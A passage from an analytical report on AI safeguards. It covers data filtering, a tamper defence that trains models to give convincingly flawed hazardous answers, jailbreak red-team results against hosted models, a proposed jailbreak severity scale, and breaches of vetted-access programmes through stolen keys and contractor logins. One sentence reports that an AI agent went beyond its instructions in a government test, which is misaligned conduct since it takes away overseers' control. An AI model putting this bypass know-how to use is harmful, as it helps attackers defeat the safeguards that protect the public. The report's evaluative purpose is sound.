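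Their models were small, handled only text and were less capable than other open-weight models of their size. The experiments tested knowledge only with multiple-choice questions about biology. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from related material, and a filter strict enough to prevent this could make the model worse at ordinary biology. Filtering seems less effective against behaviour that needs no special knowledge, such as writing abusive text. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones.

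O'Brien and colleagues also added documents with false information about dangerous biology to the training data. They found no convincing benefit over leaving the material out, and the false documents often raised the models' test scores.

### False answers after tampering

Mark Russinovich, of Microsoft Azure, used false information differently. He assumed that attackers would succeed in removing the refusals. His method, Fool's Gold, trains the model so that its answers to dangerous requests will then look convincing but often contain a serious mistake.

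Russinovich first removes the refusals from his own copy of the model and collects its answers to hazardous requests. The altered model then rewrites each answer with one critical element wrong, such as a quantity, a temperature or the order of the steps. Next, he simulates the removal of refusals during training and teaches the model to give the false answers in that state. Separate training keeps the normal model refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones as before. In later rounds, he attacks the current version, samples new answers and trains the model to prefer the flawed ones over the usable ones.

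To check that a behaviour can depend on tampering in this way, he taught a model to write a harmless marker phrase. When he trained it under the simulated attack, it wrote the phrase in 0.55% of responses before a real attack and in 99.98% afterwards. When he used ordinary training, it wrote the phrase in 78.31% of responses before the attack and in 0.14% afterwards.

He then applied the full method to eight models, and seven met the criteria he had set in advance. After he removed their refusals, an AI judge found a fatal flaw in 51% to 90% of their answers to hazardous requests. A flaw counted as fatal if the procedure would fail as written and a layperson would not know why. The rates were 27 to 84 percentage points higher than for the same models without the defence. On Gemma 4 31B, the defence raised the rate from about 2% to 86%.

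The real effect is probably smaller than estimated. A specialist in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons reviewed a sample of the judge's verdicts and confirmed about 86% of the fatal flaws the judge had reported. But the specialist also found fatal flaws in about 40% of the answers the judge had passed, and the undefended models had many more passed answers. Correcting for the judge's errors cuts the estimated gains roughly in half.

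Some answers are still correct, so an attacker could ask many times and combine the results. Russinovich tested this by combining 64 answers to each of 24 requests. This produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the requests on Qwen3-14B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B. On Qwen3.5-27B, the defence makes a single answer unreliable but does little to stop an attacker who asks many times.

Outside information weakens the defence further. When Russinovich retrained the protected Qwen3-14B on unchecked answers from another uncensored model, the share of its answers with fatal flaws fell from 83% to 30%. The retrained model still got only 38% of the critical elements right, compared with 53% for the undefended model after its refusals were removed in the same way. This attacker would have done better to start with an undefended model, so the defence protects little while comparable undefended models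 are available.

The method also has no effect on jailbreaks, which leave the weights unchanged. It suits only first releases, because if the developer has already published an undefended copy of the same model, an attacker can use that instead. Russinovich did not test attackers who compare answers from several models or check each detail against a search engine, though a determined attacker would probably try both.

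False instructions can also hurt people. Russinovich found that 6.9% of the defended models' outputs might make the procedure more hazardous, compared with 1.3% of the undefended models' naturally flawed outputs. Someone who downloads an altered copy for a legitimate purpose could receive confident false answers without knowing the model was trained to give them. He has not released any of the defended models, and says a release would need a clear warning and better checks on the false answers.

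### Testing the worst case before release

Developers can't rely on any of these defences to keep a published model's safeguards in place. They can instead test, before release, whether the model would be too dangerous without safeguards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025.

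OpenAI went beyond removing refusals from gpt-oss and retrained it to be as capable as possible at biology tasks related to creating threats and at hacking challenges, as a well-funded attacker might. The retrained model still did worse than o3, one of the company's hosted models, which OpenAI had rated below its "high" risk level in both fields. It was at most slightly better at biology than other open-weight models and did not substantially advance what was available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

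Such a test can reveal skills that a model would gain from further training, which a test that only removes refusals could miss. However, OpenAI was judging its own product, and its result depends on how well it tried to make the model dangerous. Attackers can use training methods and data that did not exist in August 2025, and OpenAI cannot withdraw the weights if an attacker makes the model more dangerous than its own test did.

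Another weakness of comparing a model with other open-weight models is that each release can raise the baseline for the next. A series of releases could each add only slightly to what people can already download, and so pass this test, but together make much more dangerous help available. Comparing models with a fixed risk level avoids this problem if the developer sets the level in the right place.

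Russinovich's experiments provide limited evidence from outside OpenAI about the smaller gpt-oss model. When he removed its refusals without adding his defence, the AI judge found fatal flaws in 45% of its answers to hazardous requests, the highest rate among the eight undefended models. This fits OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss was not especially dangerous. However, Russinovich did not train the model to get better at the tasks, so he did not test the worst case OpenAI was trying to estimate.

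## Bypassing the filters of hosted models

Anyone trying to bypass the safeguards of a hosted model has to send every attempt through the developer's computers. The developer can record the attempt, close the account and retrain its classifiers to block whatever worked, whereas someone who downloads a model can attack its safeguards in private, and one success is permanent. Developers of hosted models can also apply stricter rules to suspicious users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts the company considers higher risk.

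When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that completely preventing universal jailbreaks of the model's filters is probably impossible. Its goal was to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

A useful test of a model's filters measures how much effort it takes to find a jailbreak, how much the jailbreak unlocks and how long it keeps working. Suppose two groups each spend 40 hours finding a jailbreak. One group's jailbreak unlocks a single task and stops working the next day, while the other's unlocks every kind of cyberattack for three months. A test that recorded only whether the filters had failed would give the same result for both.

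### Missed attacks and false alarms

A classifier typically scores how likely each request is to be harmful, and the developer chooses the score at which to block it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests.

For example, suppose 100 out of a million requests are harmful. At a lenient threshold, the classifier might block 90 of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones, or about 5,000. At a strict threshold, it might block 99 of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, or about 50,000. The strict threshold would stop nine more harmful requests but also block about 45,000 more harmless ones. That could be worthwhile if answering any one of the nine might help someone build a biological weapon, but not if they were requests for information any search engine can find.

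Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The developer needs a better classifier to reduce both, as Anthropic's work on Constitutional Classifiers shows. The company trains these classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow and block.

Anthropic tested a prototype with a bounty programme and published the results in January 2025. It offered outside testers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions. None of the 183 participants found one in an estimated 3,000 hours or more. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so the result is weak evidence that a practical product would resist jailbreaks.

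Anthropic then built a more practical version. In an automated test with 10,000 artificial attack prompts, 86% succeeded against the model without classifiers and 4.4% against the model with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. But in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack this version, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight stages of the challenge, and one of them found a universal jailbreak.

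In January 2026, Anthropic described a cheaper successor with a two-stage design like the one in Fable 5. It blocked about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In about 1,700 hours of testing, testers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. The classifiers appear to have become more accurate and harder to bypass, although Anthropic organised all of these tests and the tasks differed.

### How long government experts need

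The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* provides evidence from outside the companies, based on two years of testing up to October 2025. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they tested. With these jailbreaks, they could extract forbidden information almost as accurate as the answers of a similar model without safeguards.

The report compares how long it took to bypass the filters of two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. For the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. The second required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

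This comparison shows that developers can make attacks much harder, but AISI still found recent systems that basic, widely known jailbreaks could bypass. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives similar figures from AISI's work: about five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. It also reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than hosted ones.

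More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they had resisted attacks in a public competition. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into its defences.

In 2026, AISI tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step agentic tasks. Six hours is less than the best result for biology in 2025, but biology was one of the most heavily defended subjects, so the shorter time doesn't show that safeguards had weakened.

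OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after AISI found the jailbreak, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. The test therefore gives good evidence of how much effort it took to find the jailbreak, but no independent evidence of whether the fixes worked. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes the same test.

The hours experts need to bypass filters are useful for comparing systems but don't predict how long a criminal would need. Government testers sometimes have help that a criminal lacks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the company gave the testers direct access to its classifiers' scores so they could refine their attacks more quickly. But a criminal group can spend months on an attack if the reward is large enough, and once it has found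 a jailbreak, other people can use it without repeating the work.

### Fable 5

Before Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, outsiders in the company's bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours looking for flaws in the model's safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. Other organisations that Anthropic brought in to attack the model also found none that worked on long tasks. However, AISI "made progress towards one within a brief initial testing window".

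AISI's partial success is a reason not to rely too much on total testing hours. If testers found universal jailbreaks at random and at a constant rate, finding none in 1,000 hours would suggest that each takes more than 330 hours on average (with 95% confidence). But testers differ in skill, and a specialist team may find more in a few days than people trying the same familiar ideas would in 1,000 hours.

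After the US government restricted the model, Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and outside organisations had tested the models for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak (Quartz, 2026). This is consistent with AISI's results, because AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak but had not completed one. However, the statement omits that progress, which was the most worrying result for Anthropic.

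Fable 5 refused all of the unnamed partner's single harmful requests. The partner also tried combining these requests with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 still complied with none. Anthropic ran an internal test in which an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short offensive task. Fable 5 resisted better than earlier public Claude models, but most of the tasks were simple and unlike real attacks. On more realistic tasks, Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of the system that customers use.

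The security company 0DIN reported less complete protection. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks the company already knew of worked on Fable 5 on its first day. By the same count, 91 worked on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The drop from 91 to 11 is a large improvement, but 0DIN considers 11 a minimum because it had to stop testing when Anthropic suspended the model.

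Hall's count and the partner's result don't necessarily conflict. The partner asked only about cyberattacks, and a jailbreak can succeed on a subject that the classifiers don't cover. In a count, a jailbreak that produces a rude joke also weighs the same as one that produces a working exploit. 0DIN's business depends on finding jailbreaks, and Anthropic's depends on customers and governments trusting its safeguards.

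The hours that testers spent on Fable 5 can't establish whether Fable 5.2 is as robust as Anthropic says, because the classifiers have changed.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI put more emphasis on the model's own refusals when it prepared Astra for release. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attacks that the model answered therefore fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%.

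OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes jailbreak tests run without the classifiers that protect the public product, so the results measure the model's refusal training alone. OpenAI used a fixed set of attack prompts written by other AI models, which it had instructed to get past older GPT models. The comparison with those older models is somewhat unfair, because the attacks were designed to work on them. To check that Astra had not merely learned to recognise its training examples, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to produce training data.

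Retrying helps attackers against hosted models, as it does with open-weight models. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one attack will often resist similar ones. OpenAI therefore ran a second test in which attackers could adjust their approach over several turns, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any attempt. Astra did better than earlier models in this test too.

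With the classifiers on, an attacker would have a harder time than these figures suggest, and repeated attempts would give OpenAI more chances to notice. But the company ran these tests itself, and they measure how often attacks succeed rather than how many hours an expert would need, so the results can't be compared directly with AISI's figure of six hours for GPT-5.5.

The table separates tests that measured people's time from OpenAI's automated test.

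| System and subject | Who ran the test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers prototype, 2025 | Anthropic, with 183 outside testers | Over 3,000 hours (estimate) | No universal jailbreak |
| Practical version, February 2025 | Anthropic, with 339 members of the public | About 3,700 hours (estimate) | One universal jailbreak |
| Successor, January 2026 | Anthropic | About 1,700 hours | One serious weakness, no universal jailbreak |
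| First of two leading systems, biology | AISI | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak |
| Second system, six months later, biology | AISI | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5, cyber | AISI | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic, with outside testers | Over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Fable 5 | AISI | Brief initial test | Progress towards a universal jailbreak |
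| GPT-6 Astra without classifiers, cyber | OpenAI | Automated attacks | Model refused 91.5% |

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The main measure of failure in these tests is a universal jailbreak, but most jailbreaks are narrower. Developers and governments had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was, which became a problem when a report by Amazon researchers led the US government to restrict Fable 5. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a common scale for severity, and published an early draft in July 2026.

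The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale applies only to cybersecurity. An assessor gives each jailbreak four scores:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output as good as an expert's, or help that greatly speeds up an expert's work, where misuse would have severe consequences.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores zero.
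- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A method that is already public gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero.

The sum of the scores determines a provisional level: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor can then raise the level but cannot lower it. The assessor might raise it if a narrow technique had revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to repair the weakness.

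If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the assessor puts it at level 0 without scoring the other three qualities. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that revealed the flaw in December 2021 would have had a substantial capability gain, so the assessor would have scored the other three as well. The total would have been higher if the technique also found other kinds of flaws, worked with little effort or was available online.

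Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak has a capability gain of zero. Its level therefore falls to 0, even if the technique works the first time and anyone can look it up.

Measuring severity by what the jailbreak adds makes sense, but the result then depends partly on other developers. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak filters, a jailbreak of the better-protected model becomes less severe on this scale. Adding the scores is also a problem, because a secret technique that gives experts major new abilities could get the same total as a public one that gives small advantages on many tasks. Letting the assessor raise the level helps, but makes the result depend more on judgement.

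### Had someone jailbroken Fable 5?

Two public disputes in June 2026 show how the scale would work in practice. Soon after Fable 5's release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its restrictions. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the hacker posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. The hacker also published what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

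Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said the hacker had persuaded the model to continue despite its refusals, but had not got past the separate classifiers that guard against the worst risks. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 had not produced some of the answers, and the rest contained only general information that was already public. SecurityWeek also reports that the company reviewed recent use and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous material.

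If Anthropic's account is right, the cyber answers provided no capability gain and belong at level 0. The answers about chemistry and explosives fall outside the scale. So does the system prompt, because Anthropic doesn't treat disclosure of one as a cybersecurity risk. A level 0 result still counts as a jailbreak, though, and Anthropic's own description suggests that refusal training, one of the model's filters, failed. The company used "jailbreak" in a narrower sense, which requires an attacker to get past the core safeguards and obtain meaningful help with something very dangerous.

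The Amazon finding would also be at level 0, based on Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could do the same. Anthropic said that the technique had exposed none of Fable 5's unique abilities, but its tests only compared the outputs in the report. They don't show that the technique would fail to unlock harder tasks that only Fable 5 could do. Someone would have to try it on much harder targets to establish that.

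The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic. The company redeployed Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the government's order. The repair was fairly fast, and nobody could exploit the weakness in the meantime because Anthropic had suspended the model for everyone. The repair time doesn't show how quickly the company could fix a serious jailbreak while keeping a model available.

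An obvious objection is that Anthropic was evaluating its own product. It compared the models, examined the usage records and decided what counted as a jailbreak. It then led the drafting of a scale on which the findings against its product would rank at the bottom. The company had strong commercial reasons to want that result, especially while the government was keeping its newest models off the market.

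Some outside evidence supports Anthropic's view of the Amazon report. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity, to review the report. She concluded that no jailbreak had occurred. According to Techzine, she said she was the only outside expert to have read the report. In an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, Moussouris said that Anthropic was not paying her and that Fable 5 had behaved as intended for defensive work.

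Her review is helpful but limited. Anthropic chose her and gave her the report, and she assessed what it described but did not test how far the technique could go. Her conclusions also went further than Anthropic's. The company later classed the finding as its mildest category of jailbreak and built a classifier to block it.

Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That would be a more independent check, but in its summary the company doesn't say how long the researchers spent testing, what they tried or how often they succeeded.

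The scale would be more credible if someone other than the affected developer assigned the scores, or if outsiders could reproduce the comparison with other models. Anthropic's partners include competitors that could challenge its judgement, and the company invited criticism of the draft and reports of new jailbreaks from independent researchers. In September, OpenAI said it was working with industry partners on a common rating system. It did not say whether the system would follow Anthropic's draft, or who would decide the rating if a developer and an outside researcher disagreed.

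## What vetted access has produced and how it has been breached

A developer that turns filters off for vetted users is relying on those users to do a lot of good with the model and on nobody else getting access to it. Project Glasswing, which started in April 2026, provides evidence on both points.

### What Glasswing partners found

A month after the launch, about 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported they had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

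Help Net Security reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws are rated high or critical. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems* (2026) says it was unclear whether anyone could immediately exploit the flaws in the government systems.

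The partners' total comes from a survey in which only 33 organisations supplied figures, an average of about 3,900 flaws each (Punto Informatico, *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, 2026). Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher (CNA, *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*). The programme had roughly 200 partners after June (Tolomia, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, 2026). If all 200 had found as many flaws on average as the 33, the total would be about six times higher.

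But the 33 may not be typical. Organisations that had found a lot had more reason to answer, and about 150 of the members joined in June or later, so they had less than two months to look. Outsiders can't check most of the count, because companies have good reason not to publish flaws in their own systems. The survey covers only Anthropic's programme, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI's vetted users have found.

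### How many flaws anyone repaired

Anthropic wanted Glasswing to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar abilities spread, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*. By that standard, fixing flaws matters more than finding them. Punto Informatico reports just over 9,300 patches released by October, or about 7% of the roughly 134,500 flaws. The share of flaws fixed could be higher, because one patch can fix several.

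Some companies fixed flaws quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in its Firefox browser, and Anthropic said in May that the latest Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times as many patches as usual.

Open-source software has a more detailed public record because Anthropic keeps a ledger of the flaws its own scans find. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed the ledger since it opened in May. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks down his figures for 2 November as follows.

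| Status of the finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Not yet in the public ledger | 30,617 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| In the ledger but not yet reported | 193 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 37,966 |

Garrity calls this a "staggering failure" in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Leaving out duplicates and withdrawn findings, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the roughly 5,100 flaws Anthropic had reported. The 217 fixes are only 0.6% of all findings, but that percentage unfairly counts flaws that maintainers couldn't fix because nobody had reported them. The figures also exclude the partners' 129,000 flaws, so Glasswing as a whole may have produced more than 217 fixes.

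The ledger may also omit some repairs. In September, Anthropic claimed 421 patched flaws on its dashboard, when the ledger listed 202. Garrity counted 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. Even if all 442 were repaired flaws from these scans, they would be less than 9% of the flaws reported.

The delay comes mainly from people checking the model's findings. In October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. It began sending unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, and launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. This gets reports out sooner but leaves more of the checking to volunteers.

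Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 such reports. By early November he had published 34, of which 19 were not security flaws, six were low-severity flaws, and nine still awaited a verdict. So only six of the 25 reports he had judged (24%) were real, whereas Anthropic claims a rate of 94.2% for its findings. The two rates aren't directly comparable if Anthropic calculates its rate from findings that people have already reviewed, and curl is only one project. But the difference shows how much the accuracy of the findings depended on human review.

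The model also tends to overrate how serious a flaw is. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. If Claude also produced the ratings behind the total of 33,000, that total could be too high.

Garrity points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and he takes this to mean that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws first, as Glasswing intended. Attackers never exploit most known flaws anyway, whoever finds them.

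In August, Anthropic set up a fund of $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers. Some of the credits are for automating scanning and patching, which could relieve the bottleneck. But credits pay for more use of the model, and the scarcest resource at this stage is experienced people's time.

### Whether the work needed a restricted model

Glasswing partners had a more capable model than the public, with fewer filters, so their results can't show whether the capability or the reduced filtering was responsible. Nobody has published a test in which the same team searches the same code with Mythos, a filtered version of Mythos, and an older model.

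There is some evidence that the better model mattered. TechInformed reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, compared with 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. According to a summary on daily.dev, a site for programmers, the 271 flaws Mozilla found were ten times as many as it had found with a previous Claude model. Mythos also found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system and another in a line of video software code that automated tools had tested five million times. Earlier methods had missed both flaws, but Opus 4.6 might have found them too.

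Other evidence suggests that a public model can do much of the same work. Anthropic's Claude Security helped customers patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks when it still ran on a publicly available Opus model (Opus 4.7 according to Techzine, Opus 4.8 according to CyberScoop). Any Claude Enterprise customer could use it without vetting. The patched flaws may have been easier to find or less serious than those Mythos found.

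The increase in duplicates listed in the ledger, from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, suggests the same thing. Garrity had warned that the longer Anthropic held its findings, the more often others would discover the same flaws. If that explains the increase, other people's tools could find many of these flaws too, although some of those people may have been Glasswing members using Mythos.

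Vetted access is also less necessary now, because the public filters block only some of this work and allow searches for flaws in source code. Partners found many of their flaws before the public had a model that could do this, so the head start may have made their access more useful then than it would be today.

### Recorded misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes case studies of people misusing its models, in operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and only one, a case of illicit distillation, involved Fable or a Mythos-class model.

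In two cases, attackers carried out serious attacks with the less capable models and did not need vetted access. Anthropic describes an espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and links it to the Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard. The group used AI at every stage and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. In the other case, an attacker suspected of working with the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

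The absence of Mythos from these cases is weak evidence that vetting works. About 200 organisations had access to it. Even if Anthropic could detect every misuse, finding none among 200 members would be compatible with a true misuse rate of up to 1.5% of members (with 95% confidence). At that rate, about 30 members of a 2,000-member programme would misuse the model. The early members were also mostly large, well-known companies, so they are a poor guide to the smaller firms and individuals who can now apply.

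Fable had far more users, but the public could use it for only about two of the nine months the case studies cover. Anthropic also chose notable or new cases and did not present them as a full count. Most importantly, Anthropic did the investigating itself, and it can report only the misuse it detects.

One case offers more direct evidence. Anthropic says it observed staff of Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities by distillation. The cyber safeguards made Fable's answers less useful, so Zhipu switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which its staff judged to have weaker safeguards. This is probably the one exception that Anthropic mentions. The filters on Fable seem to have worked, but the attempt continued on other models.

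### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation threatens restricted models because it can copy their abilities without their safeguards. A rival model trained on a strong model's answers learns some of its skills, but the original developer doesn't control the new model's filters or who uses it.

Anthropic says it has disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese AI companies since February 2026. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, whose campaign peaked at nearly three million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't easily check its attributions.

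All of the campaigns targeted models that anyone can use. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. Vetting probably makes distillation much harder, because distillation takes a huge number of exchanges, and an attacker rotating through thousands of false accounts can't easily get each one approved.

Vetting doesn't fully protect Mythos, because Fable has the same weights. Anthropic found that a model trained on exchanges with a leading model, a process called distillation, can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. If so, someone could train a model on Fable's answers to permitted questions and gain some of the abilities that vetting is meant to restrict. Filters that block particular subjects can't prevent this, so Anthropic also uses classifiers to look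 for signs of distillation and gives users only summaries of the model's reasoning.

### Outsiders using Mythos Preview

The best-known breach of a restricted programme involved Glasswing. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on a person familiar with the matter, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The person said the group used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity.

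Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems. It said it had no sign that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The other details come from press reports. The group reportedly got in with the login of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group guessed the model's web address.

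If these reports are accurate, better checks on customers would not have helped, because the group got in through a company that worked for Anthropic. A developer has to give testers and contractors access to a restricted model before and during its release, and the model can leak through any of them. The group had access for two weeks before the story appeared, and it is unclear whether Anthropic had noticed by then.

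The incident shows another limit of the September case studies. Unauthorized access doesn't count as misuse if the people who gain it do nothing harmful, but people with worse intentions could have used the same route.

### Stolen accounts

Other thieves have got into AI services through paying customers' accounts. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that somebody was using its customers' API keys to produce illicit content with Azure OpenAI Service, which lets businesses use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that the thieves had collected the keys from public websites. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139.

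Storm-2139 sold access to the stolen accounts. CyberScoop reports that buyers used them to make thousands of images that broke Microsoft's and OpenAI's rules. According to The Record, these included sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. The stolen keys did not switch off the filters, so the group also had to get around them. According to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, Microsoft alleges both the theft of keys and the use of technical measures to defeat the service's protections. Keys from a vetted account would have spared the group part of the work of getting around the filters.

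Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia federal court in December 2024. The court let it seize a website the group used, and Microsoft also got a code repository taken offline, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft claims its servers were illegally accessed to make unsafe AI content*. Suspected members then began emailing Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, TechTarget reported. In February 2025, seven months after discovering the thefts, Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was still working to dismantle the operation.

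The trade has since grown. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) summarises research by Google and its security firm Mandiant on criminals who break into companies' cloud accounts and resell the AI access. One resale service charged about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models. A supplier that provided the service with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million.

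These thefts involved ordinary accounts, but they show how well some of the rules for vetted accounts might work. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, an attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The seven-day limit on keys in Anthropic's Defense Access tier would have cut that to a week at most, but it would not have stopped a theft that was over in eight hours. Customers may notice a huge bill quickly, but a thief who wants a few exploits doesn't need half a million calls, so the bill may be too small to stand out.

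Stronger logins can be bypassed too. One group that Google tracks got past both passwords and multi-factor authentication by tricking people into handing over active access tokens, which prove to a service that the user has already logged in. A hardware key might not have stopped the group either, because it protects the login but not necessarily the session that follows. The limits on devices and network traffic in Anthropic's upper tiers could help, since a stolen token is less useful if it works only from the company's own machines.

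### Weak points seen in practice and weak points still hypothetical

The only weak point reported inside a restricted programme is a contractor's login, and Anthropic has confirmed only part of that story. Criminals have repeatedly used stolen keys, stolen sessions and false identities against ordinary accounts. Vetted accounts have stricter rules but are more valuable to thieves, so even a low number of thefts from ordinary accounts would offer little reassurance about vetted ones.

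False applications are a plausible but undemonstrated danger. Anthropic says that MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, set up a shell company with no obvious links to its owner and used it to resell access to American models. Getting such a company through Red Team Access would be harder, because applicants must show credentials or certified staff and recent work. But a government or a rich criminal group could buy a small security firm that already meets those conditions.

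None of these incidents involved an approved customer deliberately attacking someone with the less filtered model. Such misuse may be the hardest to detect, because legitimate penetration testing also looks like an attack. An approved user could also cause harm accidentally if an AI agent went beyond its instructions, as Mythos 5 did in the UK institute's tests.

Attackers could also target the findings themselves. Anthropic and its partners hold details of many flaws that nobody has yet repaired. Someone who stole those records would not need access to Mythos, so no filter on the model would stop them.

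## What happened where restrictions were loose for everyone

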